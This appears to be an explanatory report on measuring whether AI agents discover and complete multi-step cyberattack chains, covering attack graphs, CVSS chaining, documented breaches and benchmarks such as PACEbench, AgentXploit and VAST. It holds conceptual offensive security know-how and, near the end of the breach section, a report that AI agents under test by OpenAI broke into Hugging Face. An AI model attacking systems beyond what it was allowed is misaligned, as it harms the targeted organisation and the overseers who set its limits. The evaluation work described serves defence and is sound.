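# Measuring whether AI systems discover multi-step attack chains

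## What an attack chain is and what discovering one requires

An attack chain is a sequence of steps against a computer system in which each step produces something a later step needs, until the last one achieves the attacker's goal. The weaknesses it uses can look harmless individually. A leaked password is of little use without somewhere to log in, and outsiders can't open an unprotected folder on a machine they can't reach. But if the password works on that machine, a stranger may be able to take the company's records from the folder.

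Researchers have analysed such combinations since the late 1990s, mainly to help network administrators decide what to repair. Evaluators now ask whether an AI agent can discover a chain that nobody has described to it, and whether it can complete one. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, runs it through software tools, reads the result and picks the next. Counting the flaws that an agent reports does not answer either question. Identifying vulnerabilities in isolation is "only a small part of securing a network", an observation that was already common when Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) wrote *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*.

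### From vulnerability to chain

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a working way of using that flaw, and developing one can take most of the work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, starts each task with an input that only triggers a known flaw. The agent has to extend that input until it can run unauthorised code.

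A *link* is one step of a chain, such as exploiting a flaw, obtaining a credential or moving to another machine. Its *preconditions* are what must be true for the link to work, and its *postconditions* are what is true once it has worked. Ammann and colleagues illustrate this with a file copy between two machines. The attacker needs a command line on the first machine, the copying program, a network connection to the second machine, and a setting that makes the second machine trust the first. Afterwards the attacker's files are on the second machine. The copying program works as intended, and only the trust setting resembles a flaw. A chain can therefore include steps that no list of vulnerabilities would contain.

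The same paper defines an attack as a sequence of exploits in which the starting situation allows the first, each later one is possible once its predecessors have worked, and the last achieves the goal. An attack is *minimal* if deleting any exploit would leave some other exploit without its preconditions. That distinguishes a chain from a list of an attacker's actions. Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, in *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, describe the relation more loosely, saying that each exploit "lays the groundwork for subsequent exploits".

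### Three forms of chain

The smallest chains fit inside one program. A memory flaw might let an attacker overwrite only a few bytes. The attacker then works towards a stronger *primitive*, a limited capability such as reading memory at a chosen address, and combines several primitives into the full exploit. As one defence, operating systems randomise where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker may need one primitive to learn an address before another becomes useful.

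Other chains combine several flaws in one application. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives an example from Cybench, a collection of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In a complex task, the agent might have to find both leaked credentials and insecure code before it can build an exploit and retrieve the secret.

The largest chains cross several machines. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a tool that works out what an attacker could reach in a network, and tests it on a simulated attack over three machines. The attacker takes over a public web server and uses its position in the network to take over a file server that the Internet cannot reach. Staff workstations run programs stored on the file server, so the attacker alters one of those programs. Eventually someone runs it during ordinary work, which gives the attacker control of that workstation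 too.

These forms can nest: "take over the web server" is a single link on a map of the network, but it may contain a chain of primitives. The number of links depends on how finely someone describes the attack, which complicates grading chains by depth.

### Attack graphs

An *attack graph* is a diagram of all the links in a system, joined wherever one link's postcondition satisfies another's precondition. Red teams, which attack an organisation at its request to test it, used to draw "gigantic" attack graphs by hand, according to Jha, Sheyner and Wing's *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*.

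Sheyner and colleagues automated the drawing of attack graphs in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in their report *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Their graph is a tuple (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ ⊆ S × S is the set of possible transitions, S₀ is the set of initial states, and Sₛ is the set of success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal. Each state describes the whole network at one moment, including which services run, which machines can connect, and what rights the intruder holds on each machine. Each transition is one link in the chain, with preconditions that hold in the state before it and postconditions that hold in the state after it. An attack is a path from an initial state to a success state.

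They built the graph by adapting a model checker, a program that takes a claim about a system, such as "the intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine", and searches for a sequence of events that violates it. An ordinary model checker gives one such sequence, but the adapted version gave all of them. On a small network with two target machines and four kinds of attack, one route had four steps. The intruder takes over the first machine through its remote-login service, makes the second machine trust the first, logs in to the second as an ordinary user, and uses a local flaw there to become administrator.

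The method scaled poorly. Building the graph for the small network took about five seconds. With two more machines, four more kinds of attack and some further vulnerabilities, it took two hours, and the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, ran Sheyner's tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph with 10 million edges. One cause of this growth is that every node represents the state of the entire network, so taking the same independent steps in a different order produces a different path.

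Their own graph, which extends MulVAL, gives each node a single statement instead. It has three kinds of node:

- A leaf is a plain fact about the network, such as "this service is running".
- An AND node is one link. It works only if every fact beneath it holds.
- An OR node is a fact that the attacker can bring about. It holds if at least one of the links beneath it works.

In the network of web server, file server and workstation, "the attacker can change files on the file server" is an OR node with two links beneath it. One link exploits a flaw in a file-sharing service, and the other relies on overly permissive sharing settings. The exploit is an AND node because the service must be running and contain the flaw, and the attacker must be able to reach it. Both links require the attacker to already control the web server.

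Ou and colleagues say that the older graph illustrates "how the attack can happen" and theirs illustrates "why the attack can happen". In practice, the new graph is also smaller, growing at most with the square of the number of machines. They generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on a desktop computer of the time.

### A network with three weaknesses

Marlow Tiles, an invented company, has a public website, a gateway that staff use to connect from home, and an internal file server. An attacker starts on the Internet without an account and wants to read the payroll records.

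| Weakness | Why it is minor alone | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. An error page on the website displays the password of a little-used company account | The website does not accept that account, so the password opens nothing there | The attacker can reach the website | The attacker holds a valid company account |
| B. The staff gateway admits every company account, including those that never need it | Nobody gets in without an account | The attacker can reach the gateway and holds a valid company account | The attacker has a connection inside the internal network |
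| C. A backup folder with payroll records is open to every machine on the internal network | Outsiders cannot reach the file server | The attacker has a connection inside the internal network | The attacker can read the payroll records |

One route joins the three weaknesses, from A to B to C. A reviewer who scored each weakness separately for severity would probably rank all three near the bottom.

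In a graph with AND and OR nodes, weakness B is an AND node because it needs both a reachable gateway and an account. No fact in the network has two links leading to it, so repairing any one weakness closes the route. If a second page leaked the password of a different account, "The attacker holds a valid company account" would become an OR node with two links leading to it, and repairing only the first page would leave the payroll as exposed as before.

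### Finding links, seeing that they fit, carrying them out

To discover and complete the Marlow chain, an agent must find the links, see that they fit together, and carry them out. It can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose an agent inspects all three systems and reports three flaws: the error page reveals a password, the gateway admits too many accounts, and the backup folder lacks access control. All three findings are correct, so the agent would get full marks on a test that counts flaws. But it has missed the attack chain, because it doesn't report that the flaws together let a stranger read the payroll. Without that information, Marlow has no particular reason to fix them quickly.

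Now suppose another agent receives a note listing the three weaknesses in order and the account to use at the gateway. It follows the note and reads the payroll records, which completes the attack. A score based only on the outcome would rank this agent above the other, even though it has shown only that it can carry out a plan.

Discovering an attack chain includes recognizing which vulnerabilities do not fit into one. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about seven hundred users, and their scanner reported four vulnerabilities on the workstations. Only one, in an image-handling library, let an outside attacker in. The other three required access to the machine, which only trusted users had. After the administrators patched the library, MulVAL found no further breach of the company's policy, so they could leave the other three unpatched and avoid restarting the machines.

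Matching links is mechanical once somebody has written down every precondition and postcondition. MulVAL did it for a synthetic network of 2,000 machines in under 16 seconds. The hard part is getting the conditions right. MulVAL's rules left out flaws that leak confidential information, because the public vulnerability database it used did not specify what information would leak. Marlow's weakness A is a flaw of this kind. A person who reads the error page notices that the text is a password and wonders where it works. An agent that discovers chains has to make the same inference, for conditions that no database lists.

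Yan notes that agents built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had trouble connecting pieces of evidence on Cybench, for example when a cryptographic attack required combining pairs of messages. The finding shows that agents can lack this ability, but those models are now old, so we can't use it to judge current agents.

Carrying out a chain brings problems that attack graphs mostly leave out. MulVAL assumes *monotonicity*, meaning the attacker never loses anything already gained. Ammann and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for many analyses but concede exceptions, such as when forwarding traffic through another machine uses up the only free port. They also do not model an attacker who gets caught. A live agent can also crash the service it is attacking or lose its connection halfway.

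Sheyner and colleagues included detection in their model. Using detection rates they chose arbitrarily, they calculated a 0.2 probability that the intruder would reach the goal undetected, according to Longstaff and Wing's reprint. Adding a second monitor between the two target machines lowered that probability to 0.025, even though the links in the chain still fitted together as before.

Yan summarises a failure analysis that shows roughly how these difficulties divide in practice. Incalmo is a system for running attacks across simulated networks, and Incalmo's developers examined earlier AI attack systems. They found that 47% to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the attack, and that the systems executed 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Irrelevant commands suggest that an agent has not found the links or does not see where they lead, while incorrect execution means that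 it failed to carry out a step worth taking. Evaluators cannot distinguish these failures if they record only that the agent did not reach the goal.

In a live network the abilities are also hard to separate. An agent that obtains the password from Marlow's error page will probably try it somewhere, and may get through the gateway without having worked out the whole route. Marlow's payroll is exposed either way, but the difference matters to an evaluator who wants to predict how the agent will do on a larger network, where trying everything soon becomes impractical.

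### The parts of a test

A language model by itself only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working loop, and it can matter as much as the model. Yan reports that Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one scaffold and in 37 of 40 with another, Incalmo. Incalmo let the model give high-level orders, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and turned them into working commands. It also kept an attack graph and suggested next steps from it. The software therefore did part of the work of fitting the steps together and much of the work of carrying them out, so the score of 37 reflects both the model and the scaffold. Without the high-level orders, success fell to zero. Without the supporting services, which included the attack graph, success fell from 6–9 of ten representative networks to 1–5.

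Evaluators also limit a model's effort with a *token budget*, the maximum amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

In a *capture-the-flag task*, the evaluators hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it. The agent submits the string to prove that it succeeded. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of machines and services on which people can test attacks. A simulation of Marlow Tiles' network would be a very small cyber range, with the flag hidden among the payroll records.

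Finally, tests differ in whether the flaws are public. A known flaw, or *N-day*, has been publicly disclosed, often with a patch that many systems have not yet installed. An unknown flaw, or *zero-day*, has no public description and no patch. Both labels apply to single flaws, so a chain can consist entirely of N-days and still be new, because no public record describes how those flaws combine in a particular network.

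## How much real-world damage comes from chained flaws

Some of the most serious recent intrusions combined several software flaws that would have been much less useful to the attackers separately. But most recorded breaches begin in other ways, such as a stolen password or a phone call to the help desk. Whether chains cause most of the damage depends largely on whether the attacker's later moves through the network count as links.

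### Why attackers need chains

System designers expect some part to fail and put further barriers behind it. A phone opens incoming messages in a restricted compartment, so an attacker who takes over the message reader can reach little else. A web server usually runs under an account with few rights, its administrative functions require a login, and the company's internal machines sit behind a gateway. One flaw typically defeats one barrier. The attacker can then do only what the compromised part could do, and needs another flaw, a password or a careless setting to go further.

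A flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, let outsiders upload files to a server without logging in. Attackers could then combine it with a second flaw to run code there. The first flaw was among the three most exploited in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigates.

### Severity scores rate one flaw at a time

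Organisations often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10, to decide what to repair first. Its exploitability metrics describe what an attacker needs, such as a network connection or an account, and its impact metrics describe the harm to the system's secrecy, correctness and availability.

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, designed it to rate individual vulnerabilities. Under an older edition of the documentation, scoring "should not take into account any interaction with other vulnerabilities". LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results* quotes and criticises this rule. The later *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* has a section on chaining. In the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), chaining is still not a formal metric, but analysts may score a chain as a whole if they also list each flaw and its separate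 score.

To score a chain, the analyst takes the exploitability metrics from the flaw that is easiest to reach and the impact metrics from the flaw that does the most harm. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets an outsider run code with little effect if a user of the machine interacts with the attack. Another gives full control of the machine, but only to someone who already has an account on it. The first flaw provides the local access that the second requires, so the analyst rates the chain as full control by an outsider.

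Under the same rule, two flaws with medium scores can together have a severe outcome. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the Internet into a restricted account that can read a few unimportant files, and a second lets any account on that machine read every file. Under the version 4.0 formula, the first scores 6.9 and the second 6.8, both within the medium band, which ends at 6.9. Together they let anyone on the Internet read every file on the machine, which scores 8.7. A company that repairs only flaws rated 7 or above would leave both in place.

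FIRST's rule helps only after someone has noticed that the flaws fit together. For a single flaw, FIRST tells analysts to count only an outcome they are confident the attacker can reach. If a web server reveals an administrator's password, the analyst should count only the loss of a secret, because the attacker may have nowhere to use it. If an operating system reveals the same password to someone already logged in, the analyst should count full control. This is sensible for a public score, since the analyst cannot know every network in which the software runs. But Marlow Tiles' error page is like the web server, so its score would leave out the gateway that accepts the password.

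FIRST also warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. It leaves adjustments for the local environment to the organisation that runs the software, the only party that can see how its flaws connect.

### Four documented chains

In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Hafnium was exploiting four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The first, a request-forgery flaw, let an outsider pass as the server. Two others let anyone who had authenticated write files on the server, and the fourth let an attacker with administrator rights run code. An outsider could combine the first flaw with a file-writing flaw to control the server and read its mail. Microsoft noted that an attacker could use a stolen administrator password instead of the first flaw. The British government later said the attacks had affected more than a quarter of a million servers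 worldwide.

Ivanti Connect Secure is a remote-access gateway like the one at Marlow Tiles. In January 2024 the security firm Volexity reported that attackers were combining two previously unknown flaws in it. One let them bypass authentication and so reach the other, a command-injection flaw otherwise open only to administrators. Within days Volexity had found signs of compromise on more than 1,700 devices. At the end of the month CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to disconnect the product. Mandiant still lists both flaws beside an espionage group in its chart of campaigns connected with its 2025 investigations.

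The 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, are a less certain case. They are known as ToolShell, after an exploit that chains two flaws. The first is unsafe deserialization, in which the server rebuilds data from an outsider without checking it. The second combines path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folders, with spoofing. But Mandiant says the first flaw is enough to let an outsider run code, and says only that attackers "can" chain it with the second. Eye Security, the Dutch firm that first reported the attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems. In most of the activity Mandiant observed, the intruders explored the network and secured a foothold, but one criminal group went on to deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment.

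Of the four chains, the longest software chain was used against iPhones. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered it on its own employees' phones in 2023 and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The chain started with a message that the victim did not have to open. It used four previously unknown flaws, which allowed code execution through a font, memory corruption in the core of the operating system, a bypass of a hardware protection, and code execution in the browser. It then installed spyware that could record sound and track the phone's location. Kaspersky reported that several dozen of its employees' phones were infected.

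In three of these cases, an outsider without a password needed the chain. The Exchange file-writing flaws and the Ivanti command-injection flaw required access that another flaw supplied, and the first iPhone flaw did not give control of the phone. SharePoint is weaker evidence, because a single flaw may have been enough. The iPhone chain was the longest but has the fewest known victims. Its operators seem to have wanted particular people, and a phone has more barriers to get past than a mail server. The number of flaws in a chain is therefore a poor measure of the total harm it does.

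### Attacks that begin with one flaw or a password

Other serious attacks needed no second flaw to get in. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs. It let outsiders run code on a vulnerable server and received the maximum CVSS score of 10. But in July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and that attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted.

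Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix remote-access devices, leaked the contents of memory, including the tokens that identify logged-in users. Attackers used those tokens to take over sessions without a password or a second login check. Comcast notified about 36 million customers after one such breach.

In 2021, attackers halted the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line for the eastern United States, after entering the company's network with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second login step. They did not need an unpatched flaw to get in.

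Two large datasets show how common such beginnings are. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) summarizes that year's Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's figures cover only those of its own 2025 investigations in which it could identify how the attackers got in.

| Way in | Verizon, share of breaches | Mandiant, share of investigations |
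|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Abused or stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
| Access left by an earlier intruder | not listed | 10% |

In both datasets, exploited vulnerabilities are the most common way in, but more than two-thirds of cases began another way. Verizon's 31% is a sharp rise from 20% the year before, according to Fruge (2026), in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in*. The fall in credential abuse is harder to interpret. According to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), it fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone with an invented story.

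Some defenders argue that criminals have little reason to build chains when easier attacks work. A vice president at the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which contributes to Verizon's report, argues in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) that attackers favour the most reliable paths, which are unpatched flaws, weak credentials and deceived employees. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the "vast majority" of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. Verizon's data on criminals' use of AI is consistent with this view. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example.

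Older data on attack length support this. Verizon (2019) mapped the recorded steps of incidents and found short paths far more common than long ones. Black Duck, a software-security vendor, reads Verizon's chart as showing that the vast majority of breaches took fewer than five steps. In simulated attacks, defenders also failed to stop short paths substantially more often than long ones.

But this is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks than it looks. Many of the short paths were employees' mistakes or misuse of their own access, which need no break-in. Verizon had only recently begun to record sequences of steps, and many records lacked the detail to reconstruct one. A missing step makes a path look shorter than it was. And a path with fewer than five steps can still include all three links of the Marlow chain.

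Attackers can also reuse a chain easily, which the argument from simplicity leaves out. Somebody has to discover that two flaws fit together, but once a working exploit circulates, using it may take little skill. Mandiant tracked at least two groups that exploited the main SharePoint flaw before Microsoft's patches of July 2025, and three more that exploited the SharePoint flaws afterwards. For the SAP flaw, it counted at least four groups before the patch and six more after it. A criminal who prefers simple attacks may therefore use a chain that a more capable group discovered.

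### Whether later moves count as links

The discussion so far covers how attackers get in, but the harm usually happens later. Anyone counting chains has to decide how to treat the steps after entry.

Under a narrow definition, a chain combines at least two software flaws. By that definition, the Colonial attack has no known chain, and Citrix Bleed is a single-flaw attack. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, so at most 31% of breaches used such a chain to get in. An unknown number of the breaches in that 31% needed only one flaw.

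Software flaws also play a small part after entry. Privilege escalation is when an intruder gains more rights than the initial access gave. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* and Fruge both report that 83% of the privilege-escalation incidents in Verizon's 2026 data involved no vulnerability. Chains made only of software flaws therefore probably account for a minority of breaches.

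Even in the narrow count, a chain can be recorded as a single flaw, because one catalogue entry can cover several bugs. The third of Mandiant's most exploited flaws, in Oracle's E-Business Suite, has a single entry and gives an outsider control of the server. When the security firm watchTowr rebuilt the attack in October 2025, it found at least five distinct bugs working together.

The broader count also includes stolen credentials and moves between machines. By that count, Citrix Bleed has at least two links, since the attacker has to obtain a session token and then use it to get in. The Colonial intruders also had to take further steps between logging in and encrypting the company's data.

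Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches that Verizon studied, and many of these attacks probably qualify as chains on this count. Kutscher describes operators who target backups, login services and virtual machine management software so that the victim cannot recover without paying. Reaching those systems usually takes more rights than the first foothold provides. In 30% of ransomware cases, the attackers used access that an earlier group had gained, often through a low-impact technique such as a malicious advertisement. The first group's access is then a precondition for the second group's attack. The median time between the first group's entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a defender who dismisses the first alert as minor has almost no time to reconsider.

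Attack chains can also cross from one organisation to another. Mandiant describes an espionage operation in which the attackers compromised an online software provider and then used that access against its customers, including a US government body.

Stolen credentials also fit this count. The 13% in Verizon's data includes only breaches where credential abuse was the first recorded step, as the password-software vendor Passwork points out. Credential abuse at any stage appears in 39% of breaches. According to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak or a password-stealing software infection in the year before the attack. This figure should be read with more caution because the median small organisation in the data had seven leaks a year, so many victims would have had a recent one by coincidence.

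For its 2026 report, Verizon also built attack graphs of real organisations from their users, groups and permissions. According to Fruge, an intruder with low-level rights had about an 80% chance or better of reaching a key administrator account in 16% of the organisations. Patches addressed only about 10% of the escalation techniques Verizon considered, while better permission management addressed 65%. Fruge works for XM Cyber, which sells software for mapping such paths, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The figures also describe available routes, which attackers may not have used.

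If the broad count treats every action after entry as a link, almost every intrusion becomes a chain, and the claim that chains cause most damage means little. Counting only the actions that a later step depends on prevents some of this. For example, searching ten machines does not add ten links if the intruder uses a password from only one of them. However, published breach statistics rarely contain enough detail to apply that test.

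On the available evidence, chains of several software flaws cause some of the most serious intrusions but probably not most breaches. Chains that also use passwords, permissions and trusted connections are much more common and may well account for most of the damage. Nobody can calculate either type's share of the damage from these sources, because they count breaches by how the attacker got in and do not separate losses from chained and unchained attacks. A test built only from software flaws therefore leaves out the steps that real intruders rely on most once they are inside.

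People directed nearly all of the attacks behind these statistics, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a multi-step attack.

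## What the agent is told before it starts

Evaluators decide how much to tell an agent about its target, and that decision largely determines which ability the test measures. They may well give it a list of the target's flaws, which intruders rarely have at the start. The agent only has to exploit a flaw if it knows exactly where the flaw is, but if it knows only the address of a network, it has to find the flaws and work out which of them can be chained together.

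The table lists five starting points, using the Marlow Tiles network as the example. A *planted path* is a route to the goal that the evaluators deliberately built into the test environment.

| Starting point | What the agent receives at Marlow Tiles | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw and patch supplied | A description of the leaking error page and the code that repairs it | The agent can carry out one link |
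| Goal and target only | The website's address and an instruction to obtain a password | The agent can find and use a flaw where it has reason to expect one |
| Vulnerable machines mixed with harmless ones | The addresses of twenty company machines, most of them secure | The agent can also tell which machines are worth attacking |
| Planted path | Access from the Internet to a network in which the evaluators know that A, B and C lead to the payroll | The agent can find the links, join them and carry them out where a route certainly exists |
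| No planted path | Access to a network in which nobody has prepared a route | The agent can also discover a route that the evaluators did not know |

Comparing the code before and after a patch shows where the flaw was. Tests in the first row need flaws that already have patches, such as those in the Chromium browser's JavaScript engine that ExploitBench uses, according to Epoch AI. The Last Ones, a simulated company network from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a planted attack path.

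Evaluators can give detailed hints about a planted path or no hints about a single machine, and source code access can make either task easier, so the rows do not form a strict scale.

### From one machine to a chain

In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier tests for a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the agent knows its target is vulnerable. They built four settings that gradually remove this advantage and largely reuse the same known flaws.

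- The isolated setting has 17 tasks, each with one flaw on one machine. Human success rates on the training platform that supplied most of the flaws ranged from 30% to 86%.
- The blended setting has seven tasks with several services, and the agent does not know how many are vulnerable. Two of the tasks include harmless, up-to-date services.
- The chained setting has five tasks in which the agent can reach some machines only through others.
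- The defended setting has three tasks in which a firewall filters traffic to a vulnerable web application.

In the first chained task, a database flaw in one web service reveals the login details for a second service. Liu and colleagues had to repair a flaw that let anyone skip the second service's login, because an agent could otherwise have ignored the first link. Once logged in, the agent can run code on the second machine and use it to reach a third machine on an internal network.

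PACEbench tested seven models with its own scaffold, PACEagent, and gave each model five attempts at every task. All seven models are now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

| Model | Isolated | Blended | Chained | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.353 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.185 |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.126 |
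| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model scored zero in the defended setting. The overall score weights the blended and chained settings at 0.3 each and the other two at 0.2 each. These weights would give GPT-5 mini about 0.24 overall, which doesn't match its reported overall score, so either that score or its chained score must be wrong.

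On the first chained task, agents took over the outer server but failed at later stages, such as moving to another machine, gaining more privileges or finding the internal target. The chained scores don't show where agents failed. If each of the five tasks were scored all or nothing, every score would be a multiple of 0.2, so Claude's 0.267 must include partial credit. That score would match 4 of 15 flags if every chain has three, as the first does. Liu and colleagues describe the partial successes as chains that agents began but did not complete.

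The blended results are harder to interpret. Several models exploited a file-upload flaw when it appeared alone, but none exploited it in a blended task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless machines around it, but according to their appendix, that task contains only vulnerable services. The step limit may have contributed, since an agent had 80 steps for a single flaw but 150 for the three flaws in this task, an average of 50 each.

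PACEbench's design is still useful. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes it as a bridge between tests of isolated flaws and tests of complete attacks. Four of its chained tasks use the same three flaws as a blended task in which the agent can reach every service directly. With enough attempts, comparing a chained task with its blended counterpart would show how much difficulty the dependencies add.

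### Many targets at once

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more of the search for targets to the agent. It puts 40 vulnerable web services from hacking competitions on one virtual machine. The agent gets no description of any flaw and has to discover the services and work out what each one does.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags out of 40. The other five models found between five and eight. None submitted more than two wrong flags, so the models' main problem was missing flaws rather than claiming false successes. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services within their budgets, so they usually failed after reaching a service.

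The experiment cannot show that having many targets overwhelms agents. Measuring how much harder the number of targets made the task would require scores for the same agents on each service separately. The scaffold also removes some of the difficulty by scanning the machine, assigning each service to a separate chain of agents and giving each service its own budget. Unlike a human competitor, an agent therefore does not have to neglect one target to pursue another.

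Most of the 40 services are also unrelated to one another, so the main test measures breadth more than chaining. Rani and colleagues added two challenges that require a chain. In both, the agent has to take over a public service and then use it to find a service hidden on the internal network. Of the five flags in these challenges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each found two, and the other four models each found one. As in PACEbench, agents got through the outer layer more reliably than they got any further, although two challenges are too few to estimate a rate.

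### Finding a path and using it

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same flaws while varying what they are told, to separate failures to find an attack route from failures to use one.

AgentXploit-Bench contains 72 vulnerability instances in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Each attack chain lies inside the software and leads from something an attacker controls, such as a web request, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. On a *direct* path, the attacker's input enters through the program's own interface. On an *indirect* path, it enters through outside material that the program later reads, such as a retrieved document.

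Liang and colleagues tested a system with two roles, both using the model GPT-5.1-Codex. An Analyzer searches the source code and writes down possible attack paths, and an Exploiter tries them on the running program. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| Mode | Information supplied | All 72 | Direct (59) | Indirect (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis-only | Source code, but no running program | 71.8% | 74.6% | 59.0% |
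| Exploit-only | A description of the flaw, the attacker's goal and the running program | 88.0% | 91.5% | 71.8% |
| End-to-end | Source code and the running program, but no description of the flaw | 59.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

In analysis-only mode, people compare the reported path with the known one. The agent gets credit only if it names both the sensitive operation and a suitable entry point. In end-to-end mode, the agent must report a matching path, and an automatic check outside its control must confirm that the attack worked. The agent therefore gets no credit if it describes one flaw but exploits an easier one.

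Finding the path was a larger obstacle than using it. In the first run, the system failed end to end on 29 instances. The Analyzer missed the path on 20 of them, and the Exploiter could not use the path on the other nine.

One case shows that an agent can look at every part of a chain and still miss it. AutoGPT, one of the 12 projects, had a function that copied code from a web address chosen by the language model. The function added the user's stored GitHub name and access key to the address, and the check on the address accepted any host with a secure connection. Anyone who could influence the address could therefore receive the key. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, opened the file with this function, then moved on to one about image generation. Its final report did not connect the address with the key. The Analyzer, using the same model, recorded the whole path.

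Across the benchmark, Codex succeeded end to end on 38.4% of instances, or 46.3% when its token budget matched the two-role system's. The remaining 13-point gap could come from the written handover between the roles, but the two systems also differed in their prompts, tools and stopping rules. Liang and colleagues say they did not isolate the handover's effect.

These scores are for an auditor with the source code, which an ordinary intruder often lacks. They also depend heavily on one project, GPT_Academic, which supplied 22 of the 72 instances. In the first run, the system's end-to-end rate was 86.4% on that project and 48.0% on the rest.

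A model may also know a flaw from its training data, which the evaluators did not intend, since all 72 flaws come from public records. To test for this, Liang and colleagues renamed functions and variables, removed comments and moved files in 20 instances without changing the flaws. The Analyzer's success rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so it did not depend much on recognising the original names, but it may still have remembered the general form of an attack.

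### The same flaw with more or less explanation

*VAST* (Wan, 2026) varies the steps around a flaw without changing the flaw. VAST is a compiler that turns structured descriptions of flaws into running test services. Its source pool contains 37,990 records, nearly all public security advisories. Each selected record becomes a short path from an entry point, through a precondition, to the vulnerable operation. The compiler places that path in a business application and can add steps before it.

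At the lowest level, an agent can exploit the flaw almost immediately after logging in. The next levels add these requirements:

1. The agent must include a particular identifier with its requests.
2. It must create a business record whose values satisfy several rules together.
3. It must open a draft, amend it once and finalise it before reaching the flaw.
4. It must start the workflow again if it breaks a rule.

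The added steps can stop an agent that is able to exploit the flaw itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of nine tasks at the lowest level and none of the same nine with all four requirements. Two other models had up to 500 turns on the harder versions, and each solved one. The steps are artificial. The compiler adds them to one application, and they do not require the agent to move between separate machines.

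A generated task is valid if it passes four automatic checks. Ordinary use must work without revealing the secret, a prepared attack must succeed, attacks that omit a step must fail, and a patch must stop the prepared attack without breaking ordinary use.

Seven topics passed all four checks but were unsound. A topic is one flaw in one business setting, from which the compiler produces many tasks. Wan found these problems by reading the code of 12 recently added topics line by line. One topic was supposed to involve Kerberos, a system for network logins, but the server only looked up a ticket. Another reported that the attacker had gained full control after matching some text, without running any command. A third returned a marker from memory instead of reading a protected file. Two more did not run the mechanisms they were supposed to test, and the last two had gaps in a patch or in the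 added steps.

An agent could have solved the supposed Kerberos task without being able to attack Kerberos. The automatic checks missed this because they only confirm that a prepared attack works and that a particular patch stops it. Wan withdrew the seven topics, which left 81 topics and 1,387 tasks, and removed the Kerberos topic from earlier results. The code for 76 of the 81 topics has only been scanned automatically, so similar faults could remain.

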